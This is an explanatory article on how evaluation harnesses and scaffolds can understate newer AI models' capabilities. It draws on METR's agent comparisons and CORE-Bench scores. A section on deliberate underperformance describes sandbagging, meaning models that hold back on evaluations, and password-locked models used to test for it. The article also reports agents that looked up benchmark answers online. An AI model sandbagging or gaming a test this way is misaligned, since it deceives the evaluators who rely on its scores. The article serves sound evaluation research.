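# When test methods built for older AI models understate newer ones

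## How a capability score depends on the method used to obtain it

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing faulty software or answering exam questions, grade each attempt, and report the share that the model completes. Companies use the scores to compare products, and governments and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model could do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks without human help.

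A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To test one, evaluators have to supply prompts, tools, settings and software that carries out the model's instructions, and sometimes they give the model extra training. Evaluators call all of this elicitation, and scores depend heavily on it. On CORE-Bench, a test in which models reproduce published research, one model scored 42% under one agent program and 78% under another. If evaluators keep using methods designed for one generation of models on the next, the newer models may score below what they could reach with reasonable improvements in elicitation, a shortfall known as under-elicitation.

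### One task from prompt to grade

A scaffold is the program that turns a model into an agent that can act in steps. It supplies prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. A harness is the whole test software, which includes the scaffold, settings, limits and grading. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two terms in roughly this way, but *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses both to mean everything around the model.

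ALFWorld is a benchmark of household chores in a simulated, text-only home. In one task, the model must clean a sponge and put it on a cart. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six functions, all of which the sponge task uses. The context function assembles what the model reads: the goal, the available commands and the history so far. The model replies with text, such as a command to go to the sink, and the action function turns that reply into an operation in the simulated house. The observation function converts the simulator's response into something the model can read. The update function records what has happened for use in later prompts. The control function handles retries and stopping. The governance function handles permissions, limits (here a maximum of 50 turns) and the handover to the grader. The grader gives one point if the clean sponge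 is on the cart and zero otherwise.

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, tested an earlier and a later checkpoint (saved version) of one model in training on this task, with and without an extra layer of harness code that a second model had written to track progress and give hints. The later checkpoint finished in 14 turns without the layer, but with it hit the 50-turn limit and scored zero. The code had a bug. It looked up the model's last action under the wrong name, so it never registered that the sponge was clean and kept prompting the model to find and clean it again. The earlier checkpoint had completed the task with identical code in 16 turns or fewer. In a table of results, the later checkpoint's zero would look like a failure to do household chores.

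### The elicitation gap

Write S(m, e) for the score of model m under elicitation e on a fixed set of N tasks. If the attempt at task t earns r(t), somewhere between 0 and 1, then

S(m, e) = 100 × [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(N)] / N

Published tables usually name the model but leave out most of the method used to elicit its score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, on long agent tasks, scores reported this way cannot support any comparison between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation method is only a claim about a testing configuration.

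The elicitation gap is the distance between the score an evaluator measured, using some method e₀, and the best score within reach:

gap = max S(m, e) over all methods e within the budget − S(m, e₀)

The budget might be a number of working days, a sum of money or a list of harnesses to try. Without a budget, the maximum would range over every prompt and program anybody could ever write, and nobody could estimate it. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, likewise says in guidelines from March 2024 that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. METR therefore aims to measure the capabilities that moderate effort would reach, and calls its recommendations informed guesses.

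In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in five nearly unmodified harnesses on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. It scored 57.14% in OpenHands, 49.21% in Claude Code (the harness made by Anthropic, Claude's developer), 41.27% in openJiuwen, 34.92% in DeepSeek Harness and 30.16% in PI. An evaluator who had only PI would have reported a score 26.98 points below the best of the five. Trying more harnesses, or modifying these further, could raise the best score found but not lower it. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because each task counted once and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be somewhat above the true one.

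### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model can do a task if there is at least one method under which it does the task. One success is therefore enough to show the capability, but a failure rules out only the method the evaluator tried, and perhaps only that attempt with it. In the same experiment, the model Kimi K3 worked out a complete design for one repair task under OpenHands, then sent the same malformed editing command four times. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, so the attempt ended with no code written. The same design passed under PI and openJiuwen.

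A success is evidence of capability only if it is genuine. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched online for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the problem, and METR warns of lucky guesses and memorised solutions. A harness with a lot of built-in, task-specific help may also solve part of the task. The success then reflects the model and harness together, and is weaker evidence of what the model can do.

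Failures are still useful evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below 10% on those Terminal-Bench tasks in all four harnesses that Li and colleagues gave it, and the harnesses are unlikely to explain all of that. Repeated failure under varied and competent methods makes a real limit more likely, though it can't prove one.

### How to tell that a method has aged

A large elicitation gap does not show that a method has aged. The method may have been poor from the start, for every model. What marks ageing is that the old method costs the new model more than it cost the old one. Take the method that evaluators built around the old model, and a version that they have refitted to the new model, and run both models under both. The quantity of interest is the interaction:

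[S(new, refitted) − S(new, old)] − [S(old, refitted) − S(old, old)]

In each bracket, the model comes before the comma and the method after it. The first bracket is the new model's gain from refitting, and the second is the old model's gain from the same change. Three invented cases illustrate this.

| Invented case | Old model, old method | Old model, refitted method | New model, old method | New model, refitted method | Interaction |
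|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better for everyone | 50 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Aged | 50 | 52 | 60 | 75 | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Aged, with the ranking reversed | 50 | 45 | 46 | 70 | 24 − (−5) = 29 |

In the top row, the refitted method is simply better software. The old method understated both models equally, so the new model leads by 15 points under either method. In the middle row, the new model leads by 10 points under the old method and by 23 under the refitted one. In the bottom row, an evaluator who kept the old method would report that the new model was 4 points worse than its predecessor, but under the refitted method it is 25 points better. The old model scores 5 points lower under the refitted method, as might happen if it still needed some help that the evaluators had taken out.

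An evaluator needs all four runs to tell the two situations apart, because testing only the new model before and after refitting the method shows a gain either way (10 percentage points in the top row, 15 in the middle row). Percentage points are also misleading near the ends of the scale, since a model that already scores 95 can gain at most 5, however badly the method suits it.

The two checkpoints from *JoMoHa* give a real two-by-two table, if removing the extra layer counts as the refit. Across all the evaluation tasks, the earlier checkpoint scored 82.5% without the layer and 78.5% with it, while the later one scored 48.0% and 31.0%. The interaction is (48.0 − 31.0) − (82.5 − 78.5) = 13 points. But the later checkpoint was much weaker because the training run had gone wrong, and most of its decline remained when Wu and colleagues removed the layer. The table therefore shows an unchanged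 harness lowering scores more as a model changes, but it doesn't show the harness holding back a better model.

Changing the harness can also reverse a ranking. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 7.94 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30.16 points in PI. The two models are contemporaries from rival companies, so this interaction isn't caused by an ageing method, but it is calculated in the same way. For larger grids, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compute a residual for each pairing of model and harness. They take the pairing's result, subtract the model's average and the harness's average, and add the overall average. They apply this to the share of runs that end normally, whether or not the answer is right. In a two-by-two grid, the residual for the new model with the refitted method is exactly a quarter of the interaction above.

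*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold roughly preserves the order of models even when it shifts their scores, and argues that a harness can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one on hard tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, no harness led on average across seven models. The differences that did appear were specific to particular pairings of model and harness, and a harness that did better than another with one model could do worse with a different model.

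### What changed with reasoning models

Earlier chat models started answering immediately. Evaluators who wanted them to show their steps had to ask, and many benchmark prompts from that period include such a request. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or DeepSeek R1, have been trained further, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. They write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for one.

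The output is therefore much longer, and the provider may withhold the reasoning in it from the user. In a task of many steps, the harness has to keep that reasoning available or the model loses it. Some important features are also now set outside the prompt. OpenAI tells developers that teams can overlook reasoning controls and state management, for example, because these are partly in the API configuration. An evaluator who carries over only an old prompt can easily miss them. Setting everything to maximum doesn't solve the problem, since Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of their runs.

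Developers now also train agent skills into models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes planning, tool use, checking and error recovery as moving from the harness into the model's parameters. A harness that still does these jobs may duplicate or interfere with the model's own way of doing them.

### Four ways a method ages

Some methods compensate for a weakness that newer models no longer have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic's engineers added resets, which cleared the window and handed the job to a fresh agent with notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this habit and that the resets had become "dead weight". Unneeded resets don't always lower a score, but they use tokens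 and time, so a model under a tight limit may complete fewer tasks. It is also hard to know in advance which parts of a harness are unneeded. An Anthropic engineer first tried making radical cuts to a later harness for building whole applications, but the reduced version performed worse than the original. He then removed one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, he dropped the division of work into short sprints but kept the planning step, because without it the model built less ambitious applications.

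A method can also prescribe steps that are worse than the ones the model would choose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers against carrying over every instruction from older prompts. Those prompts often spell out the process in detail because earlier models needed help to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 the detail can narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. This is a vendor's advice to customers, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. It is still plausible that such instructions are harmful rather than just unnecessary, because a capable model that follows instructions faithfully will also follow bad ones.

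A model's score also depends on the interface, because a model trained with one set of commands and formats may do worse with another. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* notes that developers tune some scaffolds and model families to each other, through tool definitions or training. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained under a minimal harness did sharply worse once the tools around them changed. However, a developer's own harness does not always give its model the best score. In their tests, Claude Code gave Claude its best score on two of three benchmarks, and Codex, OpenAI's harness, never gave GPT-6 Astra its best. Scaffolds can also be incompatible with a new model. When OpenAI dropped one request parameter for o3 and o4-mini, several scaffolds that relied on it broke. Kapoor and colleagues, who repaired them, warn that scaffolds can also fail silently, so that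 the only sign is a lower score.

Output limits and parsers (the code that picks the answer out of the output) often date from a time of short replies. A cap that left a chat model plenty of room may cut a reasoning model off before it answers. In Li and colleagues' setup, OpenHands would have capped output at 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by default, but they raised the cap to 128,000. The score also depends on what happens at the cap. PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the model's partial reasoning and asks it to continue. Of the 100 runs that openJiuwen resumed this way, 48 went on to score above zero. An updated method can also raise a score without improving the answers, purely by picking up answers that the old parser missed. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) includes this among its checks on any claimed gain. Such a gain still counts as a correction for under-elicitation,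 because the old score was too low if the model had the right answer all along.

### Deliberate underperformance and faulty tasks

Scores can also be too low because of deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging and which evaluators need to distinguish from under-elicitation. A developer might train a model to fail the tasks in a particular evaluation without removing the underlying abilities, a worry METR raises on behalf of outside evaluators, or the model might hold back of its own accord. In the notation above, the obstacle is then in m, whereas in under-elicitation the model is making a real attempt and the obstacle is in e. Better prompts and tools may do nothing for a model that is holding back. But METR argues that active elicitation makes this kind of gaming harder, and suggests that evaluators test their procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers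 have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

A faulty task can also lower a model's score. METR's list of such faults includes incorrect automatic scoring, missing files, ambiguous instructions and online services that no longer work. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer fails under every prompt and scaffold, so the best reachable score drops along with the measured one and the elicitation gap may be zero. A wrong answer key is a fault in the task, while a parser that cannot read a new model's way of writing a correct answer is a fault in the harness. METR sorts failures by how easily evaluators can fix them, so it lists both as failures that do not reflect a real limit of the model. A wrong answer key most affects the model that would otherwise have been right, which is usually the newer one. The newer model's progress then looks smaller than it is, much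 as it does under an outdated method, but refitting the method to the model will not correct the score.

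## METR's agents, from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5

METR has changed its agents several times since the first reasoning models appeared. In 2024, a simple agent that had worked well with chat models worked poorly with the first reasoning models. In later tests, METR compared its agents with more elaborate commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and saw no clear improvement from switching.

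### The first reasoning models

In the summer of 2024, METR tested OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o in a simple scaffold on 77 tasks from 30 families. The tasks cover software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning, research and reasoning, and take people from a few minutes to several hours. GPT-4o did about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task, though the error bars were large. It scored above GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet and slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

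OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, followed within weeks. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists GPT-4o on 7 August 2024, o1-preview on 12 September, and o1 together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 31 January 2025. METR had about ten days with o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Both models reasoned and planned well, but o1-preview did not perform well as an agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1-preview and o1 both seemed to have trouble using tools and reacting to the results of their own actions.

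METR spent a few days changing the scaffold, which substantially improved o1-preview's results. Even so, METR found that neither o1-preview nor o1-mini exceeded the best public model it had tested. It said it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do, because their reasoning was strong, a little work on the scaffold had helped a lot, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

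The large gain from so little work is the most informative of these. The score was still rising when the time ran out, so a month's work, say, might have raised it a good deal further. If several days of changes had barely moved the score, METR could have argued that a few more would not move it much either. After the release, agent programs such as AIDE, which searches through many versions of a piece of code, got substantially better coding results from o1-preview.

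METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one OpenAI released, so the result might also understate the released model. In February 2025, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed DeepSeek-V3 level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below o1 and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR therefore rated o1 above the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas five months earlier o1-preview had not outperformed the best public model. Both the model and the scaffold had changed in the meantime, so the rankings alone can't show how much each contributed.

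### ReAct and Triframe, step by step

Most models in the study by Kwa and colleagues ran in a basic scaffold called Modular. It is very similar to ReAct, a scaffold named after a 2023 design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. One of METR's tasks, which takes a person about 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The model has to infer the conversion rules from example files. In a loop of this kind, the work goes as follows:

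1. The scaffold sends the model the task, the available tools and the history so far.
2. The model reasons about what to do and writes one command, for instance to print an example file.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, or the error message, to the history.
4. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit.

The model chooses only one command in step 2, and the scaffold runs it even if it is badly formed. The model then has to notice the error and do something different next time. Reacting to results was one of the things o1-preview and o1 seemed to do badly.

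METR first built Triframe for o1-preview. Triframe takes the history and uses the same model in several stages to choose the next command. First, an advisor writes a plan. Then actors propose six commands in parallel, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it, so that a bad plan doesn't affect every option. Raters then give each command two scores between −2 and 2, and the scaffold runs the command with the highest average.

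Suppose, in the conversion task, one actor proposes to print two example files and gets scores of 2 and 1, averaging 1.5. Another proposes to write the whole script at once and gets 2 and −1, averaging 0.5. If no other candidate scores higher, the scaffold prints the files and discards the other five commands. This rating stage can screen out a malformed or hasty command before it runs, but each command that runs requires one plan, six proposals and twelve scores.

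The paper lists o1-preview with the "duet" scaffold and o1 with "triframe", and describes the two together. It reports no test that removes the advisor, the actors or the raters one at a time, so it is unclear which of them helped. Triframe's extra stages compensate for a weakness in picking commands, so a later model that picks good commands by itself might not need them.

To reduce the risk of tuning the scaffolds to the test, METR developed them on separate tasks outside HCAST, the suite that supplied most of the longer test tasks, and used no task-specific prompts. An improvement in o1's score is therefore unlikely to come from hints about particular test tasks. Kwa and colleagues name better elicitation as one way to extend the work.

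### Different scaffolds on one trend line

The paper's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. People with relevant expertise first attempt the tasks, which gives each task a human time t. The researchers then fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

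Here h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task with t = h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. In Triframe, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. Because the formula uses logarithms, a ratio between two horizons is a natural way to express an elicitation gap.

Across models released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days. On that trend, a change of scaffold that lengthened one model's horizon by a quarter would equal about 67 days of progress. The paper lists one scaffold for each model, including Modular for GPT-4o and Triframe for o1. This is reasonable for showing what each model can do with a suitable agent, but the four-run comparison described earlier would also need GPT-4o in Triframe and o1 in Modular. METR's old agent had probably become less suitable for newer models,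 but without these runs the size of the effect is unknown.

The same difference in scaffolds complicates one of the paper's findings about how models fail. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and 32 failed runs by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in 2. The researchers take this as evidence that models have become better at adapting to mistakes. However, GPT-4 ran in Modular and o1 ran in Triframe, where raters can reject a repeated command before it runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the scaffold. The scaffold probably doesn't explain all of it, because the researchers also saw better recovery from mistakes in GPT-4o, which ran in Modular.

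Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's. The paper suggests that this was either because o1 was failing on harder tasks or because of a quirk of o1. If it was a quirk, a better prompt might have reduced it, in which case o1's horizon would understate what the model could do even with its own scaffold.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's agent

METR tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, and later with Claude Opus 4, and saw no major improvement over its own general-purpose scaffolds in either case. The comparison matters because Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, so METR's scaffolds could hold those models back.

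In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model built for coding. In METR's main scaffold, the model had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 to 350 minutes). METR estimated that its horizon in Codex was less than one hour. METR also tried a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, which replaces old history with a summary when the context grows too long. This scaffold also seemed to do worse than the main one.

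If the Codex estimate is about right, an evaluator who relied on OpenAI's own agent to get the best performance from OpenAI's model would have reported a horizon less than half as long. METR calls these findings preliminary because it couldn't run the alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. It suspects that Codex is designed for a somewhat different way of working, and METR had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold than its main one.

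The model also used OpenAI's newer programming interface, the Responses API, which had no option for requesting several replies to one prompt at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest until then. The model used the larger budget productively, but gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

METR again had little time. It got its first checkpoint on 4 November and a second on 7 November, and OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second was the final one. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected the results. It collected the published results after that and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

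Unlike with o1-preview, METR stated an upper bound this time, though it covered OpenAI's models over the following six months. METR projected past growth forward and took a value near the top of the range, which gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It then raised the bound to 20 hours to allow for other ways of doing the projection. The bound is valid only if the starting figure has no large elicitation gap, and METR relied partly on OpenAI to establish this. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this independently.

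METR also checked whether faulty tasks were lowering the score. When it left out seven problematic tasks, the model's horizon rose about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the faulty tasks had understated both models' horizons but not the newer model's progress over the older one.

### Claude Code and Codex against ReAct and Triframe

In February 2026, METR published a more careful comparison, using a newer task suite and newer versions of both commercial agents. METR had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. A METR researcher then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

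| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Token budget | Bootstrap samples in which the developer's scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, but with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, and the model can start subagents to search the code or plan its next steps. Both use far more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds do, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. The researcher modified both agents to tell the model how many tokens it had left and to retry requests that had timed out.

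To check whether the set-up was broken, the researcher read transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's scaffold. In some cases, METR's scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or newlines, so the researcher re-scored those runs. This search mainly finds errors that hurt the commercial agents, so the corrections were more likely to help them than METR's scaffolds. Even so, the commercial agents did not come out clearly ahead. The researcher also had a language model scan all the runs for cheating and reviewed the ones it flagged.

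The token budget was another possible problem, because Claude Code and Codex might need more tokens than METR's scaffolds. The researcher plotted each agent's horizon against the number of tokens used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the curve had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million. The horizon barely changed, which makes it unlikely that the budget had lowered Claude Code's horizon by much, though METR describes the new figure as preliminary.

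### What 50.7% and 14.5% mean

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks and runs in a test. In METR's usual version, as Kwa and colleagues describe it, a program randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. Each sample can repeat some items and omit others, so it is like a slightly different version of the test. To compare two scaffolds, one calculates both horizons in each sample and counts how often each scaffold has the longer one.

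Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in roughly 85%. This is some evidence in Triframe's favour, but it is well short of the usual standard for statistical significance, which would need one side to win in about 97.5% of samples. The 14.5% figure is also not the probability that Codex is the better scaffold in general, because the samples all come from METR's tasks and can't account for problems that affect every run, such as a poorly adapted version of Codex.

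The shares also don't measure how large the differences are. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons is roughly normally distributed across samples, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The share of wins is then Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A share of 50.7% gives μ = 0.02s and a share of 14.5% gives μ = −1.06s. Converting these means into ratios requires knowing s. The next table uses two invented values, for which one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 1.2 or 1.5 in the ratio.

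| Assumed standard deviation | Claude Code's horizon ÷ ReAct's (95% range) | Codex's horizon ÷ Triframe's (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 1.00 (0.70 to 1.43) | 0.82 (0.58 to 1.18) |
| Factor of 1.5 | 1.01 (0.45 to 2.23) | 0.65 (0.29 to 1.44) |

The same 14.5% is therefore compatible with a horizon 18% shorter in Codex or one 35% shorter. Even in the top row, Claude Code could plausibly lengthen Opus 4.5's horizon by 43% or shorten it by 30%. A non-significant result means only that the range includes 1. To show that two scaffolds are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide beforehand what difference would matter, say 25%, and then show that the whole range lies within that limit. None of the four ranges in the table lies within a 25% limit.

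The real ranges may be narrower or wider than these. The estimate of a single horizon is very uncertain, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and it partly cancels out when both scaffolds are tested on the same tasks. METR concludes only that Claude Code and Codex don't make a huge difference for these two models, and probably don't for other recent models either.

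### Reasons for caution

METR describes its versions of Claude Code and Codex as unpolished and thinks that small changes, such as a prompt that discourages the model from giving up early, could bring moderate gains. METR also had some problems with timeouts, which it expects had little effect. Because of a scoring issue, both agents ran one of the 69 HCAST task families without the messages about remaining tokens.

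OpenAI also makes a specialised model, GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the Codex scaffold much better than GPT-5 does. The METR researcher chose GPT-5 because it allowed a more direct comparison with Triframe, and doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. But even a doubling would be a large effect, equal to about seven months of progress on the trend in the time-horizon paper.

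The transcripts suggest why the extensive engineering behind Claude Code and Codex brought little benefit. People mostly use these tools interactively and check the work as it progresses, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report and an offer to do more, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The researcher wonders whether the model is reluctant to return to items it has ticked off. In another task, where the agent could query a function only a limited number of times, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results. These are impressions from individual runs, and the researcher did not test whether removing the to-do lists would help.

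METR's result may also not hold for other tests, since the choice of harness mattered a great deal when Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench. METR compared only two scaffolds per model, and chose its own scaffold for the comparison from ones it knew well.

METR's comparison left out two pairings, Opus 4.5 in Triframe and GPT-5 in ReAct. Its preliminary measurements of them suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct, the simpler loop, and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If this holds up, METR happened to compare each commercial agent with the stronger of its own two scaffolds, and Claude Code might have looked better against Triframe. It would also mean that Triframe had not become a handicap for every newer model, since GPT-5 still benefited from it about a year after METR built it for o1-preview.

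The METR researcher thinks Triframe suits reasoning models in general rather than OpenAI's in particular, but the measurements cover only one model from each company, which is too few to tell. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, METR chooses a scaffold for each new model after trials on a small development set, and the options include Claude Code and Codex.

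## CORE-Bench: one model scoring 42% and 78% under two scaffolds

METR saw no clear difference when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead of METR's own scaffold. But on CORE-Bench, a similar switch raised the same model's score from 42% to 78%.

### Reproducing a published result

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Its tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine on CodeOcean, a website that hosts research code in runnable form. Of these papers, 45 are for development and 45 for testing. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code and a README file but no ready-made software environment. It has to install the right libraries, find and run the right command, and use the output to answer one to eight questions. One question asks for the correlation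 between two measurements in a plot of kitchen air quality. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose results they could reproduce, with code that runs in under 45 minutes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a selection bias towards projects that already work. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on messier research. But the selection is useful for comparing scaffolds, because few failures should come from impossible tasks.

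### The instructions in CORE-Agent

Siegel and colleagues made CORE-Agent in 2024 by adapting AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program. They read logs of its failures on the development papers and added hints against the most common ones, which took a few days. The prompt for the hardest version includes these instructions:

- List the packages that the code needs, and install them before running anything.
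- Run Python through the shell and never through AutoGPT's own command for Python files, which can't find newly installed libraries.
- Change folders with a special command, not with the usual `cd`.
- Extract text from PDFs with a program called pdftotext, and convert HTML files to PDFs or images before reading them.
- Before asking a vision model about an image, print the full list of files, pick the five most relevant to each question and look at all five.
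- When unsure what to do, guess.

Some of these instructions work around faults in AutoGPT's tools, and others make up for the model's poor planning. One seems to be missing the word "not", since it tells the agent to include environment variables in shell commands and then to use absolute paths "instead". CORE-Agent also checks in code that the answer file exists and has the right labels.

The changes raised GPT-4o's score on the hardest version from 6.7% to 21.5%. On the easiest version, where the agent only has to find answers in finished output, GPT-4o rose from 36% to 60% and the weaker GPT-4o-mini from 9% to 44%. Siegel and colleagues concluded that such guidance helps weaker models most, and predicted that stronger ones would need less of it. But on the hardest version, both models gained about 14 to 15 points.

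For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the Princeton-led team later built CORE-Agent with smolagents, a Hugging Face agent library that let them swap models easily. The prompt above belongs to the earlier AutoGPT version, and its instructions about AutoGPT's commands would serve no purpose in the new one. But Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) still describes CORE-Agent as containing lower-level instructions that worked well for less capable models.

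### Four models in two scaffolds

In late November 2025, HAL published a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better with a scaffold that used Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his results and confirmed a score of 78%. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists Claude Code results for three more Claude models. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 45, which the table gives first.

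| Model | CORE-Agent, standard setting | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code | Claude Code minus the better CORE-Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 (29%) | 15 (33%) | 21 (47%) | +6 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 (51%) | 19 (42%) | 19 (42%) | −4 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 (38%) | 20 (44%) | 28 (62%) | +8 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 (42%) | 19 (42%) | 35 (78%) | +16 tasks |

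Kapoor's announcement uses the better of each model's two CORE-Agent scores, one from the standard setting and one from the high setting, which allows 4,096 tokens of reasoning. This choice slightly favours CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5's run cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent at the standard setting, so extra spending does not explain its higher score in Claude Code.

With Opus 4.1 as the old model and Claude Code in place of the refitted method, the interaction is

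(78 − 42) − (42 − 51) = 36 − (−9) = 45 points

or 20 tasks out of 45. The ranking also reverses. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 was 9 points behind its predecessor, and in Claude Code it was 36 points ahead.

Every Claude score in the table comes from a single run. If a model passes a share p of 45 tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / 45)

The standard error is about 7.4 points for a score of 42% and 6.2 points for 78%. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard error is √(7.4² + 6.2² + 7.4² + 7.5²), or about 14 points, and its 95% range runs from roughly 17 to 72 points. This calculation treats the four runs as independent, but they used the same tasks, so some of the error probably cancels and the true range may be narrower.

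The estimate of 45 points is probably too high. Opus 4.1's 51% was the highest of the 24 CORE-Agent scores on the leaderboard, so luck probably raised it somewhat. At the high reasoning setting, Opus 4.1 scored 42%, the same as in Claude Code. Using that score lowers the estimated interaction to 36 points, with a range of about 8 to 63. GPT-4o's results in the original study indicate how much luck matters. It solved about 10 of the 45 tasks in a single run, but 14 in at least one of three runs and only 4 in all three.

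Of the four models, only Opus 4.5 changed by clearly more than the sampling error. It gained 36 points, with a range of about 17 to 54, while the ranges for the other three all include zero. Comparing the two Sonnet models also gives little sign that the method is ageing. With Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 gained 8 tasks and Sonnet 4 gained 6, a difference of only 2 tasks, or 4 points. There are too few tasks to rule out a much larger effect, but the evidence for ageing on CORE-Bench comes almost entirely from Opus 4.5.

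### From 78% to 95%

Changing the scaffold raised the model's score from 42% to 78% under the original grading. Correcting the grading by hand and removing one task then raised it to 95%.

To allow for randomness in the papers' code, Siegel and colleagues had run each paper three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. For three results with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is approximately m ± 5s. If the runs gave 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, an answer between about 0.76 and 0.86 would pass. But most of the questions have answers that don't vary between runs, so s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The grader then rejects a correct answer that differs only in a distant decimal place. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid interpretations of them.

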